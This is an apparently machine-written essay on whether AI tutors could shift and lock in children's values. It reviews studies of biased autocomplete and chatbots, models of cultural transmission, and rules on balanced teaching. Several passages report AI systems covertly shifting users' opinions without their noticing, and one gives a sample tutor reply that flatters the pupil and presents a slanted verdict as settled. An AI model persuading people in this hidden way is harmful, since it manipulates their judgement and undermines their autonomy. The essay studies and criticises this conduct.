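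In the first experiment, people wrote about whether education should use standardised tests. Those who saw AI autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing moved towards that view. Another group saw a list of arguments for testing instead, and their attitudes moved less, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The second experiment covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights for felons. The suggestions were liberal on two of these topics and conservative on the other two, and people's attitudes shifted towards the suggestions in both cases.

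Biased AI autocomplete shifted people's opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them.

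Warning people about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote with its help, made no difference to its effect on their views. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief education about AI offers some protection. Perhaps people can resist an argument when they expect one, but find it harder to notice AI's influence on sentences they regard as their own.

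Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how AI suggestions change writers' views by interviewing 19 people and analysing 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced some of the work of thinking up ideas. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

Biased chatbots can also influence people's decisions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which participants acted as a city mayor and divided a budget between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They then discussed their plan with a politically biased chatbot and made a final decision. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's bias, whichever party they had supported beforehand.

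These effects look much larger than that of the eight-week chatbot, probably because all participants had to think about the topic and most of the surveys came immediately afterwards. Essay help also makes pupils think about the topic. A pupil who writes about the land reform with a slanted assistant spends an hour on the subject and writes the slanted argument partly in their own words.

### Moral judgements

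Most of these experiments concern policies, on which many people have no firm opinion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgements, which are closer to basic values. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

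When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so some of the change may not be due to the chatbot. Teng and colleagues say further checks ruled this out, but the average for the neutral conversations combines high and low first ratings, so shifts towards the middle would cancel out.

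The paper also reports that the effect grew over the two weeks, from a standardised effect of 0.18 to 0.41 compared with the neutral conversations. These figures do not match its test statistics, which give about 0.49 and 0.31 when each is divided by the square root of the number of people. The effect probably lasted for two weeks, but there is little reason to think it grew.

### Comparing chatbots with schooling

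To compare these results with the effects of schooling, we need to convert percentage points into SDs. One way is to assume that opinions follow a bell curve and that people answer "yes" if their opinion is above a certain point on it. The formula is:

effect in SD = z(share after) − z(share before)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In Haryana, the gender-equality classes raised the share of answers favouring equality from 64.6% to 70.1%. The difference in z is 0.527 − 0.375, or about 0.15 SD, close to the 0.18 SD that the researchers measured directly.

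| Exposure | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments during eight weeks of chatbot use | 0.034 SD | Not measured |
| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 SD | Not measured |
| One 14-minute conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | About 0.4–0.5 SD | About 0.06–0.08 SD after 5–10 months |
| Haryana classes, about 20 hours | 0.18 SD after 3½ months | 0.16 SD after two years |
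| China's new politics textbooks, trust in officials | Not measured | 0.25 SD about one to four years after leaving school |

The figures for the 14-minute conversation are based on an assumed standard deviation of 25–30 points for answers on the 100-point scale. They include only people who answered both surveys.

Converting a change in share into standard deviations (SD) can be badly inaccurate. A rise of 21 percentage points implies a shift of at least 0.53 SD, whatever the starting share, but the open conversation that produced this rise moved the attitude scale by only 0.36 SD. The two measures evidently responded differently. The size of an SD also depends on who takes part, so a 5-point shift is 0.25 SD in a group whose answers have an SD of 20 points but 0.17 SD in a more divided group with an SD of 30.

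Persuasion rates are also hard to compare. If nearly everyone in the eight-week experiment started out opposed to what the chatbot argued, the rates are about 1% for hidden arguments and 21% for open persuasion. The median was 8% for China's textbooks, and the rate was about 16% for the Haryana classes. But the chatbot rates cover a single policy, with no long wait before the survey, while the textbook rate covers many beliefs among students who had left school years before.

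These problems can't easily explain such a large difference in how long the effects last. Almost nine-tenths of the Haryana classes' effect remained after two years, while about a seventh of the AI conversations' effect remained after less than a year. Repetition or the presence of classmates could explain the difference.

The experiments also help show how much conversation adds to a written message, which China's textbook reform could not. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation was 41% or 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, depending on the model. This advantage is much smaller than the difference between open and hidden persuasion.

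### Why children might react differently

None of these experiments followed children's values over a course of lessons with an AI tutor. Hackenburg and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 or over, and the participants in Hong Kong had an average age of about 23. The longest exposure was eight weeks, but a child might use a tutor for ten years.

Children might be easier to persuade because they are less inclined to argue with a tutor, and they have good reason to defer to one that is nearly always right about algebra. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which adults all debated with the same AI, but some believed it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in arguing. Telling pupils that their tutor is an AI might therefore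 make them easier to persuade.

Children have also had less time to form opinions, and the results from *Knowing Taiwan* suggest that weak beliefs are easier to change. A ten-year-old may have no view on a land reform, so the tutor's account could be the first one they hear.

But pupils may seldom use the tutor, as happened in Tennessee. A ten-year-old may also be unable to follow the densely packed facts that made the AI so persuasive to adults. Adolescents' views change a great deal anyway, as they did in Haryana's comparison schools, so later experience could easily outweigh a tutor's influence.

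Parents, friends and teachers can also correct a tutor. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. If a teacher hears that a tutor has made a false claim about the land reform, the teacher can correct it too, but a judgement about whether the reform was fair would be harder to correct.

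Children's trust and lack of settled views would mostly make each conversation with an AI tutor more persuasive. However, children use tutors little, and contact with other people limits how much of the effect lasts. These limits probably matter more at present than the added persuasiveness, but they depend partly on how schools use the tutor. If a school replaced teachers' lessons with hours of AI tutoring, its pupils would have more of these conversations and spend less time with the adults most likely to correct them.

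## How values pass from one generation to the next

The fifth condition for lock-in is that a change in one cohort's values reaches their children. Even if an AI tutor changed the cohort's values for life, the change would otherwise end with them. The hypothetical civics lesson had a much larger long-run effect if children started where their parents ended than if they started afresh. Real children are somewhere in between, because they learn some values at home and others elsewhere. Economists have a simple model of this mixture that also helps work out what a tutor might add.

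### Parents, role models and minorities

In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) model a society with two competing values, in which each parent has one child. The parent passes on their own value with probability τ. If that fails, the child copies someone picked at random from society, such as a teacher.

Half the people in the town believe that adults must house their ageing parents. If q is the share who believe this, a believer's child becomes a believer with probability τ + (1 − τ)q, and anyone else's child does with probability (1 − τ)q. When τ and q are both 0.5, these probabilities are 75% and 25%. The difference between them is always τ.

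If both groups of parents are equally successful, q never changes, because as many children switch in one direction as in the other. If one group is more successful, the share moves like this:

next q = q + q(1 − q) × (believers' τ − other parents' τ)

Suppose believers succeed in passing on their value with probability 0.6 and other parents succeed in passing on theirs with probability 0.5. The share of believers rises from 50% to 52.5% in one generation, reaches 90% after about 22 generations, and keeps approaching 100%. If the probabilities stay fixed, even a small advantage eventually eliminates the other value.

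Bisin and Verdier's contribution was to let parents choose how hard to try. They assume "imperfect empathy", which means that parents want the best for their children but judge the children's choices by their own values. Trying takes time and money, and it only makes a difference if the child would otherwise have picked up the other value. That is likely when few people share the parent's value and unlikely when most do. In *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023), a survey of later research, the simplest version of the rule is:

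τ = (1 − share of society with the parent's value) × how much the parent minds the child holding the other value

Suppose both groups mind equally, with a strength of 1. If believers are 10% of the town, their τ is 0.9 and the majority's is 0.1, so the believers' share rises to about 17% in the next generation. Majority parents try less hard because their children will probably absorb the majority value anyway. The shares settle where both groups try equally hard, which here is 50–50. If believers minded one and a half times as much as the others, both values would still survive, but believers would settle at 60%.

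This result depends on families working harder when society disagrees with them. In a variant that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", children learn a value directly from a parent only if a role model outside the family supports it. Minority parents rarely find one, so a group that falls below a certain size disappears. An AI tutor could have the same effect if children came to trust their parents' views only when the tutor confirmed them.

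Variety can also disappear when values are a matter of degree. Suppose two families score 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale of duty to parents, and each child ends up halfway between their parents' score and the average of 5. The children score 3.5 and 6.5, and the grandchildren 4.25 and 5.75. Simple blending like this reduces variety, but Bisin and Verdier's survey describes later models in which parents' efforts preserve it even on a continuous scale.

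### What a tutor would add

The survey also describes a 2016 model by Jean-Paul Carvalho that replaces the random role model with an institution, such as the education system or mainstream media, that passes on a mainstream value. An AI tutor would probably be only one of the outside influences on a child. The extension below uses invented numbers for illustration and is not a published model.

Let s be the tutor's share of outside influence, and a the probability that it teaches the value in question. A child who doesn't take their parent's value learns from the tutor with probability s, and otherwise copies a random person. If τ is the same for both groups:

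next q = q[1 − (1 − τ)s] + (1 − τ)s·a

For a tutor with a shared slant, a is the same for every child. For a mirroring tutor, a is 1 for believers' children and 0 for the others. The table starts from τ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, with a = 0.9 for the slanted tutor.

| Tutor | Believers after one, two and three generations | Gap between the two groups' children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50 points |
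| Slanted, s = 0.2 | 54%, 57.6%, 60.8% | 50 points |
| Slanted, s = 0.8 | 66%, 75.6%, 81.4% | 50 points |
| Mirroring, s = 0.2 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 60 points |
| Mirroring, s = 0.8 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 90 points |

The slanted tutor makes the population more uniform. Two people picked at random from the starting population disagree half the time. After three generations, they disagree 48% of the time if the tutor supplies a fifth of outside influence, and 30% if it supplies four-fifths. In both cases the share of believers approaches 90%, the tutor's own a, but it takes about seven generations to get halfway there with the smaller influence and fewer than two with the larger. A tutor that pupils seldom use would therefore need a couple of centuries to produce the same change that a dominant one could produce within a person's lifetime.

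The mirroring tutor causes entrenchment. The gap between the two groups' children is τ + (1 − τ)s, which is 0.6 at s = 0.2. A child's chance of leaving the family's value then falls to 20%, from 25% without a tutor. The effect compounds over generations. Without a tutor, the great-grandchildren of believers are 12.5 percentage points more likely to be believers than the great-grandchildren of non-believers. With the mirroring tutor, the difference is about 22 points at s = 0.2 and 73 points at s = 0.8.

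A third kind of tutor might reflect the population as a whole, because its developer keeps retraining it on what people write. If a always equals q, nothing drifts. But training on people's ratings can turn a modest majority among raters into a model's default answer. If 60% of the town were believers and the tutor always taught the majority's value, their share would rise to 64%, 68% and 71% over three generations at s = 0.2. The town would move toward consensus even though nobody had chosen to slant the tutor.

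### Whether parents would push back

τ is fixed in all these figures, but in Bisin and Verdier's model parents adjust it in response to what their children hear elsewhere. If both groups mind with a strength of 1, as in the earlier example, their response cancels the slanted tutor's effect completely. At s = 0.2, believers make less effort and their τ falls to 0.42, while the other parents' τ rises to 0.58, so the town stays at 50–50. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and parents who minded half as much would offset only about a third of the tutor's effect.

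Besides talking to their children, families can resist the values that schools teach. *Resisting Education* (Carvalho, Koyama and Williams, 2024) models minorities who "drop out" by investing less in schooling, or "tune out" by paying for other teaching that offsets it. Communities may also set up their own schools or campaign to change the curriculum. According to the paper, this resistance can make it impossible for a policymaker to eliminate a minority's values, but marginalised groups also become poorer. Families who distrusted a national AI tutor could face the same trade-off if avoiding it meant giving up good help with maths.

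Parents can also overcompensate for outside influence. Bisin and Verdier's survey describes a model in which parents who expect peers to pull their children towards the middle teach a more extreme version of their own values. Under some conditions, families on opposite sides then move further apart with each generation.

The school studies offer less evidence of pushback from parents than the theory would suggest. Parents' ideology made no clear difference to how Taiwan's 2006 curriculum affected students, and in Haryana the children of conservative parents changed about as much as other children. To push back, parents also need to notice what the tutor teaches. In another model from the survey, variety in values can disappear when a minority overestimates its size and so makes too little effort to pass on its values. A mirroring tutor might encourage this mistake, because each family that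 read the tutor's replies would find agreement with its own values.

### The feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models absorb people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then absorb the users' strengthened beliefs in later training. Eventually the whole population could settle on a false belief that new evidence hardly affects.

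In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it. People never talk to one another, but they all tell the AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back to everyone. It gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as they place in their own belief.

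The problem is double counting. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what that person told the AI earlier. Each time an old opinion passes from the AI to all the users and back, its weight is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong number. If it is 1 or less, new measurements correct them and everyone reaches the truth. With 100 people, the product is 4 if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2, but only 0.25 if both are 0.05.

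Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, since with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. They add that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. Their basic model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns independently of people. It also assumes a question with a true answer, but no measurement can settle whether adults ought to house their parents. For values, the model is useful for what it shows about growing confidence. A tutor that copied the population caused no drift in the earlier illustration, but it could still make people less willing to change their minds.

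The team also simulated 100 agents with opinions on four topics taken from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not retire after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, an "authority" read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the agents then revised their views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. On the Ginsburg question, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

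One small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the authority and every agent. The convergence may therefore reflect how that model responds to an expert more than how people would, since people have friends and experiences of their own. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, a limitation Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the chat logs can show

The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the team arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. Diversity was high if two concepts picked at random from users' messages tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or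 religion.

On this measure, diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The team then checked whether the trend bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, as it should if each version had absorbed more of its users' beliefs. It did at all three switches they could test, though other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. In a separate analysis of heavy users, all six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were statistically significant (the main measure had a p-value of 0.07).

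There are several other possible explanations, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped. People may have moved certain kinds of work between the cheap and the expensive model, though the team doubts that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts. Other things that changed over the year could also have affected the trends. And a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer training data. If it were better at programming, for example, people might ask it different questions.

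Even a real fall in the diversity of concepts would not show that people's values had become more alike. Two users who both ask about abortion count as similar even if they disagree about it completely, and a user who stops asking about religion may still hold the same beliefs. The logs are an early sign that people's conversations change in some way when models do, but that is far from enough to show lock-in. They also come from general chatbot users, not from children learning with a tutor.

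### Evidence from German towns

Evidence about real families covers much longer periods. In their 2012 paper, Voigtländer and Voth also used old election results to test whether local attitudes pass between generations. They sorted towns into thirds by their votes for anti-Semitic parties and the Nazis between 1890 and 1933. In 1996 and 2006, committed anti-Semites were about 50% more common in the top third than in the bottom third, a difference of roughly two percentage points. Almost nobody who had voted in the 1890s was still alive. Some of what looks inherited may instead date from the Nazi years, because they found in their 2015 article that anti-Semitism had hardly any link with voting before 1914 among people born outside the 1930s.

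The 2012 paper also has evidence on how attitudes spread. In the 1996 survey, about 75% of respondents said that their family agreed about foreigners, and 69% said the same of their friends. Old voting patterns predicted people's views of Jews mainly among those who reported agreement, and the link was weak or absent where family members disagreed. Voigtländer and Voth caution that they cannot tell whether agreement makes attitudes persist or persistent attitudes lead to agreement, but the pattern suggests that hearing a second view at home may affect whether attitudes persist.

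Immigrants' children help separate the influence of family from that of surroundings, because their parents did not grow up with the town's attitudes. People who had immigrated to Germany showed no clear tendency to share their neighbours' hostility to foreigners, but the children of immigrants tended to share it, even though it was directed at people like their own families. They probably picked it up outside the home, for instance at school. Attitudes to Jews had also persisted more strongly in the towns where immigrants' children had moved closest to local opinion.

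After 1945, millions of ethnic Germans fled from eastern Europe, and the authorities placed them largely according to where housing still stood. In places that took in many of them, old votes predicted modern attitudes much less well. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, the newcomers changed which people a child might copy. A dominant AI tutor could do the reverse by giving children in every town the same role model, whoever their neighbours were.

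### Evidence from Chinese mothers and children

De Vera, Garcia-Brazales and Lin (2026), in *Educating for Growth, Breeding Skepticism*, looked for effects of China's Compulsory Education Law of 1986 on the children of people affected by it. The law required nine years of schooling, so the study tests whether the effects of more schooling pass to children. It does not test whether the effects of a new message do, as a study of the later rewriting of politics textbooks might.

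People young enough to be covered by the law stayed in school about 0.8 years longer on average. As adults, they were slightly less willing to accept the official view that prosperity requires wider income gaps, and slightly more worried about corruption. Together, these answers shifted by about 0.06 standard deviations.

The team then compared 1,443 children of people in these cohorts, using questions about whether society rewards hard work and intelligence, whether income gaps should grow, and how much they trusted officials. Children whose mothers were subject to the law scored about 0.15 SD lower on an index of their answers, meaning they were more sceptical. The father's exposure to the law had no clear effect. De Vera and colleagues suggest that mothers have more influence on what children learn at home.

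They call this evidence "suggestive", and it does warrant caution. When the analysis leaves out the father's exposure, the estimate for mothers falls to 0.12 SD and is only marginally significant. It is also about twice the effect on the parents' own generation, which would be surprising if mothers were simply passing on their opinions, though the two surveys asked different questions. More schooling may have changed other things about the home, such as its income. The comparison also holds the child's birth year constant, so mothers affected by the law were generally younger when they gave birth.

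The main results for the parents are no longer statistically significant when the team allows for steady trends across birth years, although the estimates stay similar in size. The children were under 15 and most still lived at home, so they might later abandon these views.

Evidence of persistence across generations is stronger for religious belief than for political opinions. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, point to pervasive evidence that ethnic and religious traits survive. Families often organize festivals, marriages and friendships around these traits, but few do so around a view of land reform. A tutor's effect on political opinions might therefore fade over fewer generations than an effect on religious belief would.

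### What could break the chain

Children usually keep the same parents as they grow up, but developers replace language models often. A child who starts school at six and leaves at eighteen could learn from a dozen versions of a tutor. If those versions leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out. In the illustration, a tutor with an a of 0.9 for half those years and 0.1 for the other half would not push the 50–50 town in either direction.

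Retraining a model does less to remove its slant if each version inherits that slant from the one before. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes how a model's outputs re-enter the training data and shape the culture that the next model learns. Wu, Kang and colleagues simulate this loop in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) and find that heavier reliance on AI can tip people and models into a state with little diversity. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that the loss of variety could also make each generation slower to improve on what it learned from the last. These are theoretical arguments about culture and knowledge in general, and none measures children's values, but they give a reason to doubt that frequent retraining alone will remove a slant.

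New suppliers could help in the same way as varied updates if their tutors really differ. In the Swedish writing tests, models from several countries supported much the same proposals. Choice also has a drawback, because if believers' families all picked one tutor and everyone else picked another, two slanted tutors would have the same effect as one that mirrored its users.

A newly elected government can deliberately change a tutor's slant by ordering different instructions. Suppose the dominant tutor in the table had raised the share of believers to 81%, and a new government then made it neutral (a = 0.5). The share would fall to 69% in the next generation. With the less influential tutor, it would only fall from 61% to 60%. A more influential tutor can therefore spread a slant quickly and also reverse it quickly, so it matters a great deal who can change the tutor.

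But voters may not want the change. An 81% majority that shares the tutor's values, and that the tutor helped create, would have little reason to complain about them. Bisin and Verdier's survey describes a related model of nation building, in which a state divides a fixed budget between public goods that support a national identity and other goods. Because spending more on one means spending less on the other, the society tends to become uniform. A government that benefits from a tutor's slant would have a similar reason to keep it.

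Adolescents can also stop values from being passed on. In the basic model children only copy, but teenagers sometimes adopt a view because an adult dislikes it. If one pupil in five took the opposite side from a tutor with an a of 0.9, the tutor's effective a would fall to 0.74, and the long-run share of believers would fall to the same level. Bisin and Verdier (2026), in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, review newer models that include oppositional attitudes and people who switch identities. It is unknown whether children would rebel against a patient tutor as readily as against a parent.

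A mirroring tutor would respond differently to rebellion, because it follows the pupil's views and not the parents'. If a sixteen-year-old told it that she no longer believed in housing her parents, it would start giving her arguments for her new position. The 60-point gap in the table is based on the assumption that the tutor keeps repeating the family's view, so it overstates entrenchment among teenagers who voice their doubts. But a child who has only heard one side may have fewer doubts.

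## Rules on balanced teaching and how they apply to AI tutors

A child who has heard only one side of a question at home may still hear another at school. Germany, the European Court of Human Rights and England each have a standard meant to ensure this, and all three are older than AI tutors. A slanted tutor would fall short of all three, but none of them places a duty directly on the company that makes the tutor.

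### A sample conversation

Suppose a country's parliament is debating whether to compensate families who lost farms in a land reform two generations ago. A fifteen-year-old asks her school's AI tutor whether the reform was fair, and mentions that her grandmother was a tenant farmer. The tutor praises the question and replies that the reform was fair because it gave land to the people who worked it. It adds that the owners lost some property, then asks her to name three ways the reform helped families like hers.

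Everything in this reply except the verdict may be true, but the tutor has left out the forced evictions, the disagreement among historians and the debate in parliament.

### Germany's Beutelsbach Consensus

In 1976 a state agency for civic education brought together German educators who disagreed sharply about what civics should achieve. They did not settle that dispute, but Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, explains that the meeting produced three principles for teaching, which German civics teachers came to accept generally:

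- Teachers must not overwhelm pupils, by any means, with opinions the teacher thinks desirable, because this stops pupils from forming their own judgement.
- Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship or politics.
- Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

A later version of the principle about interests adds that pupils should see problems from the perspective of everyone affected and share responsibility for society as a whole.

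The tutor's reply breaks the rule on controversy because it presents a disputed verdict as settled. It probably also breaks the rule against overwhelming pupils, since its question allows only answers that favour the reform and makes the reform a matter of loyalty to the pupil's grandmother. It also does not help the pupil work out what the compensation bill would mean for her own family or for the families who lost their farms.

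Reinhardt also says that a teacher need only moderate when a class already disagrees, but must introduce other points of view when everyone agrees. An AI tutor usually talks to one pupil at a time, so it is nearly always in the position of a teacher whose class agrees, and it does the opposite of what Reinhardt recommends if it mirrors the pupil's views.

A teacher may also provoke a bored class with a one-sided opinion, but must explain the tactic afterwards. Doing this would be riskier for an AI tutor, because the pupil might close the program before the tutor explains.

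### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. *Compulsory curricula and human rights* (Mawhinney, 2025) traces this right to the years after the Second World War, when delegates wanted to stop any state from monopolising children's upbringing as the Nazis had.

The court set out its test in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), after Christian parents objected to compulsory sex education. It ruled for Denmark, holding that a state may teach subjects that touch on people's beliefs as long as it does so in an "objective, critical and pluralistic" manner and does not aim to indoctrinate.

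Norway failed this test in *Folgero and Others v. Norway* (2007), by nine votes to eight. About half the items in its compulsory religion course concerned Christianity alone. The court accepted this, given Norway's history. But the law also aimed to give pupils a Christian upbringing, and it required "thorough" knowledge only of Christianity. Parents could withdraw their children from parts of the course, but they first had to find out what each lesson would contain and sometimes give reasons that might reveal their private beliefs. The court also ruled that the state had to teach fairly in its own schools even though heavily subsidised private schools were available.

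The UK Supreme Court applied the same test in 2025 to a primary school in Northern Ireland, where a girl from a non-religious home had begun saying a prayer she learned at school. *Religious Education in Northern Ireland* (Sandberg, 2025) explains that parents do not have to prove that the state meant to indoctrinate. A right to withdraw a child does not solve the problem if using it could place an undue burden on the family, for instance by singling the child out.

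The reply about land reform is neither critical nor pluralistic. If a state school assigned the tutor, the state would probably remain responsible, because its duty covers every function it takes on in education. If the whole class used the tutor, letting one child opt out might single her out in the same way.

However, the convention protects convictions, which the court defines as serious and coherent views, rather than opinions. A family's view of a land reform might not qualify. In the Norwegian case, the court also judged the law and the curriculum, not what teachers had said in class. A tutor's slant could come entirely from the model's training, and the written curriculum would still look fair.

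### Sections 406 and 407 in England

Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come to pupils' attention at school or in activities the school organises.

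The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) defines "partisan" as one-sided and balance as a "fair and dispassionate" approach. Schools need not give every view equal time, but where practical they should present at least two that differ significantly. They don't need to present an opposing view on the evidence for climate change, but they may need to when teaching about policies to tackle it. Historical events count as political only if they bear on current debates.

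The compensation bill makes the land reform a current issue, so the tutor has probably promoted a partisan view. Under the guidance, presenting such a view as undisputed fact is a subtle form of promotion.

But using one slanted source does not necessarily break the law. In a case about a film on global warming, reported in New Law Journal's *R (Dimmock) v Secretary of State for Education and Skills* (2007), the judge ruled that sending the film to schools with guidance was not in itself political promotion. A teacher could likewise show the class the tutor's reply and ask what it leaves out. The law offers less protection when the pupil is alone with the tutor, and section 407 may not apply at all if she asks her question at home in the evening.

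A reply that met all three standards would give the agreed facts, such as how many farms changed hands and how many families the government evicted. It would then set out the best case for the tenants and for the owners, explain what historians and politicians still dispute, and ask the pupil which considerations matter most to her.

### Teaching values without indoctrinating

These standards do not require neutrality about everything. English schools must actively promote democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance between people of different faiths. The Department for Education also treats freedom of speech and opposition to racism as shared principles, which schools may teach without presenting an opposing view.

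The main argument for teaching such values is that balance depends on them. If pupils mock a classmate's religion, that classmate may stop speaking, and the rest will hear fewer views. Reinhardt expects a teacher with a bitterly divided class to get pupils to agree on basic rules before the debate starts. The Beutelsbach principles themselves assume that independent judgement is worth having, though some families would rather their children learned obedience.

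The opposing argument is that whoever writes the list takes a side. The rule of law appears among both England's fundamental values and China's core socialist values, but the two governments mean different things by it. In *Getting politics out of the classroom*, O'Brien complains that an English school cited its "school values" while taking sides on a piece of legislation. Democracies also have disputes over how to teach history. The historian Saburo Ienaga brought three lawsuits over how Japanese textbooks treated the country's wartime conduct (ISRF, 2026).

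The English guidance uses public consensus to help separate shared principles from political issues, but this does not solve the problem because consensus varies between countries and changes over time. Women's right to work outside the home might count as a shared principle in one place and a political issue in another. Judges disagree too, as they did in the nine-to-eight vote on Norway. Mawhinney argues that deciding what counts as objective is not itself objective, and that the court's test neglects children's own rights.

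Three tests assess how a school teaches a value rather than which value it teaches. The first is openness to reasons. The UK Supreme Court described teaching pupils to accept beliefs "without critical analysis" as indoctrination. The second is honesty about disagreement, which the Beutelsbach rule on controversy requires. The third is freedom to dissent, meaning that a pupil can reject the value without losing marks or being shamed. The Haryana gender-equality classes do fairly well on openness to reasons, but less clearly on freedom to dissent, because parents had no formal way to withdraw their children.

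The tests can also apply to an AI tutor. It could teach that people should tolerate other religions, as long as it explained why, said that people disagree about where tolerance should end, and helped a pupil who wanted to argue against tolerance.

However, each test is weaker for an AI tutor than for a human teacher. An AI tutor can produce more arguments in a minute than a fifteen-year-old can answer, so openness to reasons may do little to protect the pupil. It can also admit that people disagree but present a weak version of the other side. A tutor that agrees with whatever the pupil says would easily pass the test of freedom to dissent.

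### Current rules for AI in schools

A head teacher's duty to provide balanced teaching applies to an AI tutor's supplier only if a contract or product rule imposes it. Most current rules deal with privacy, safety or discrimination instead.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which sets England's standards for AI products, comes closest to addressing mirroring. It tells suppliers to avoid flattery, unjustified confidence and pressure to conform. Products should remember what pupils write only if it is relevant to learning or needed for monitoring, which would give a tutor less to mirror. Products should also log prompts and replies, and suppliers should test new versions for safety before release.

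Schools in England have a duty of balance, but the product standards do not mention political balance or refer to that duty. Under the standards, tutors should give hints and ask questions before offering full answers, and the sample tutor could do all of that while steering the pupil to one conclusion. The department is working with Oxford researchers on examples to illustrate the standards, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined classroom scenarios. A question about a disputed policy would be useful to include.

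The European Union's AI Act classes some educational uses as high-risk, including systems that decide admissions, monitor cheating in exams or evaluate what pupils have learned. The last category includes evaluations used to steer a pupil's learning, so it probably covers a tutor that sets exercises according to test results. A tutor that only answers questions may fall outside it. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check their data for bias that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no standard of political balance, but a parent could argue that a political slant threatens a fundamental right, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects parents' convictions in education.

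*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) reports that only a few US states have laws on how schools manage AI. Oklahoma requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom. This could catch a slant in a lesson plan, but nobody can review a live tutor's replies in advance. Knox wants every tool to pass a bias test before a district can buy it. Most of the test concerns discrimination, such as whether a tool treats the same essay differently when the pupil's name changes. Evaluators would also check for slant by looking at whose history the tool tells in full.

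Some districts have restricted AI. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced restrictions for all ages. A moratorium keeps all AI tutors out of schools, including slanted ones, but children can still use chatbots at home.

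### Microsoft's pledges and the replies to them

On 2 December 2026 Microsoft published a guide for parents that explains how its AI works in schools and what educators can control. The guide builds on the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a contract that Microsoft signed in September with the National Academy for AI Instruction, the teachers' unions' training academy. American districts can add the contract's terms to their own agreements with Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reports that districts that do so can cancel their agreements or seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms. By December about two dozen districts had expressed interest, and Anthropic had also adopted the standard.

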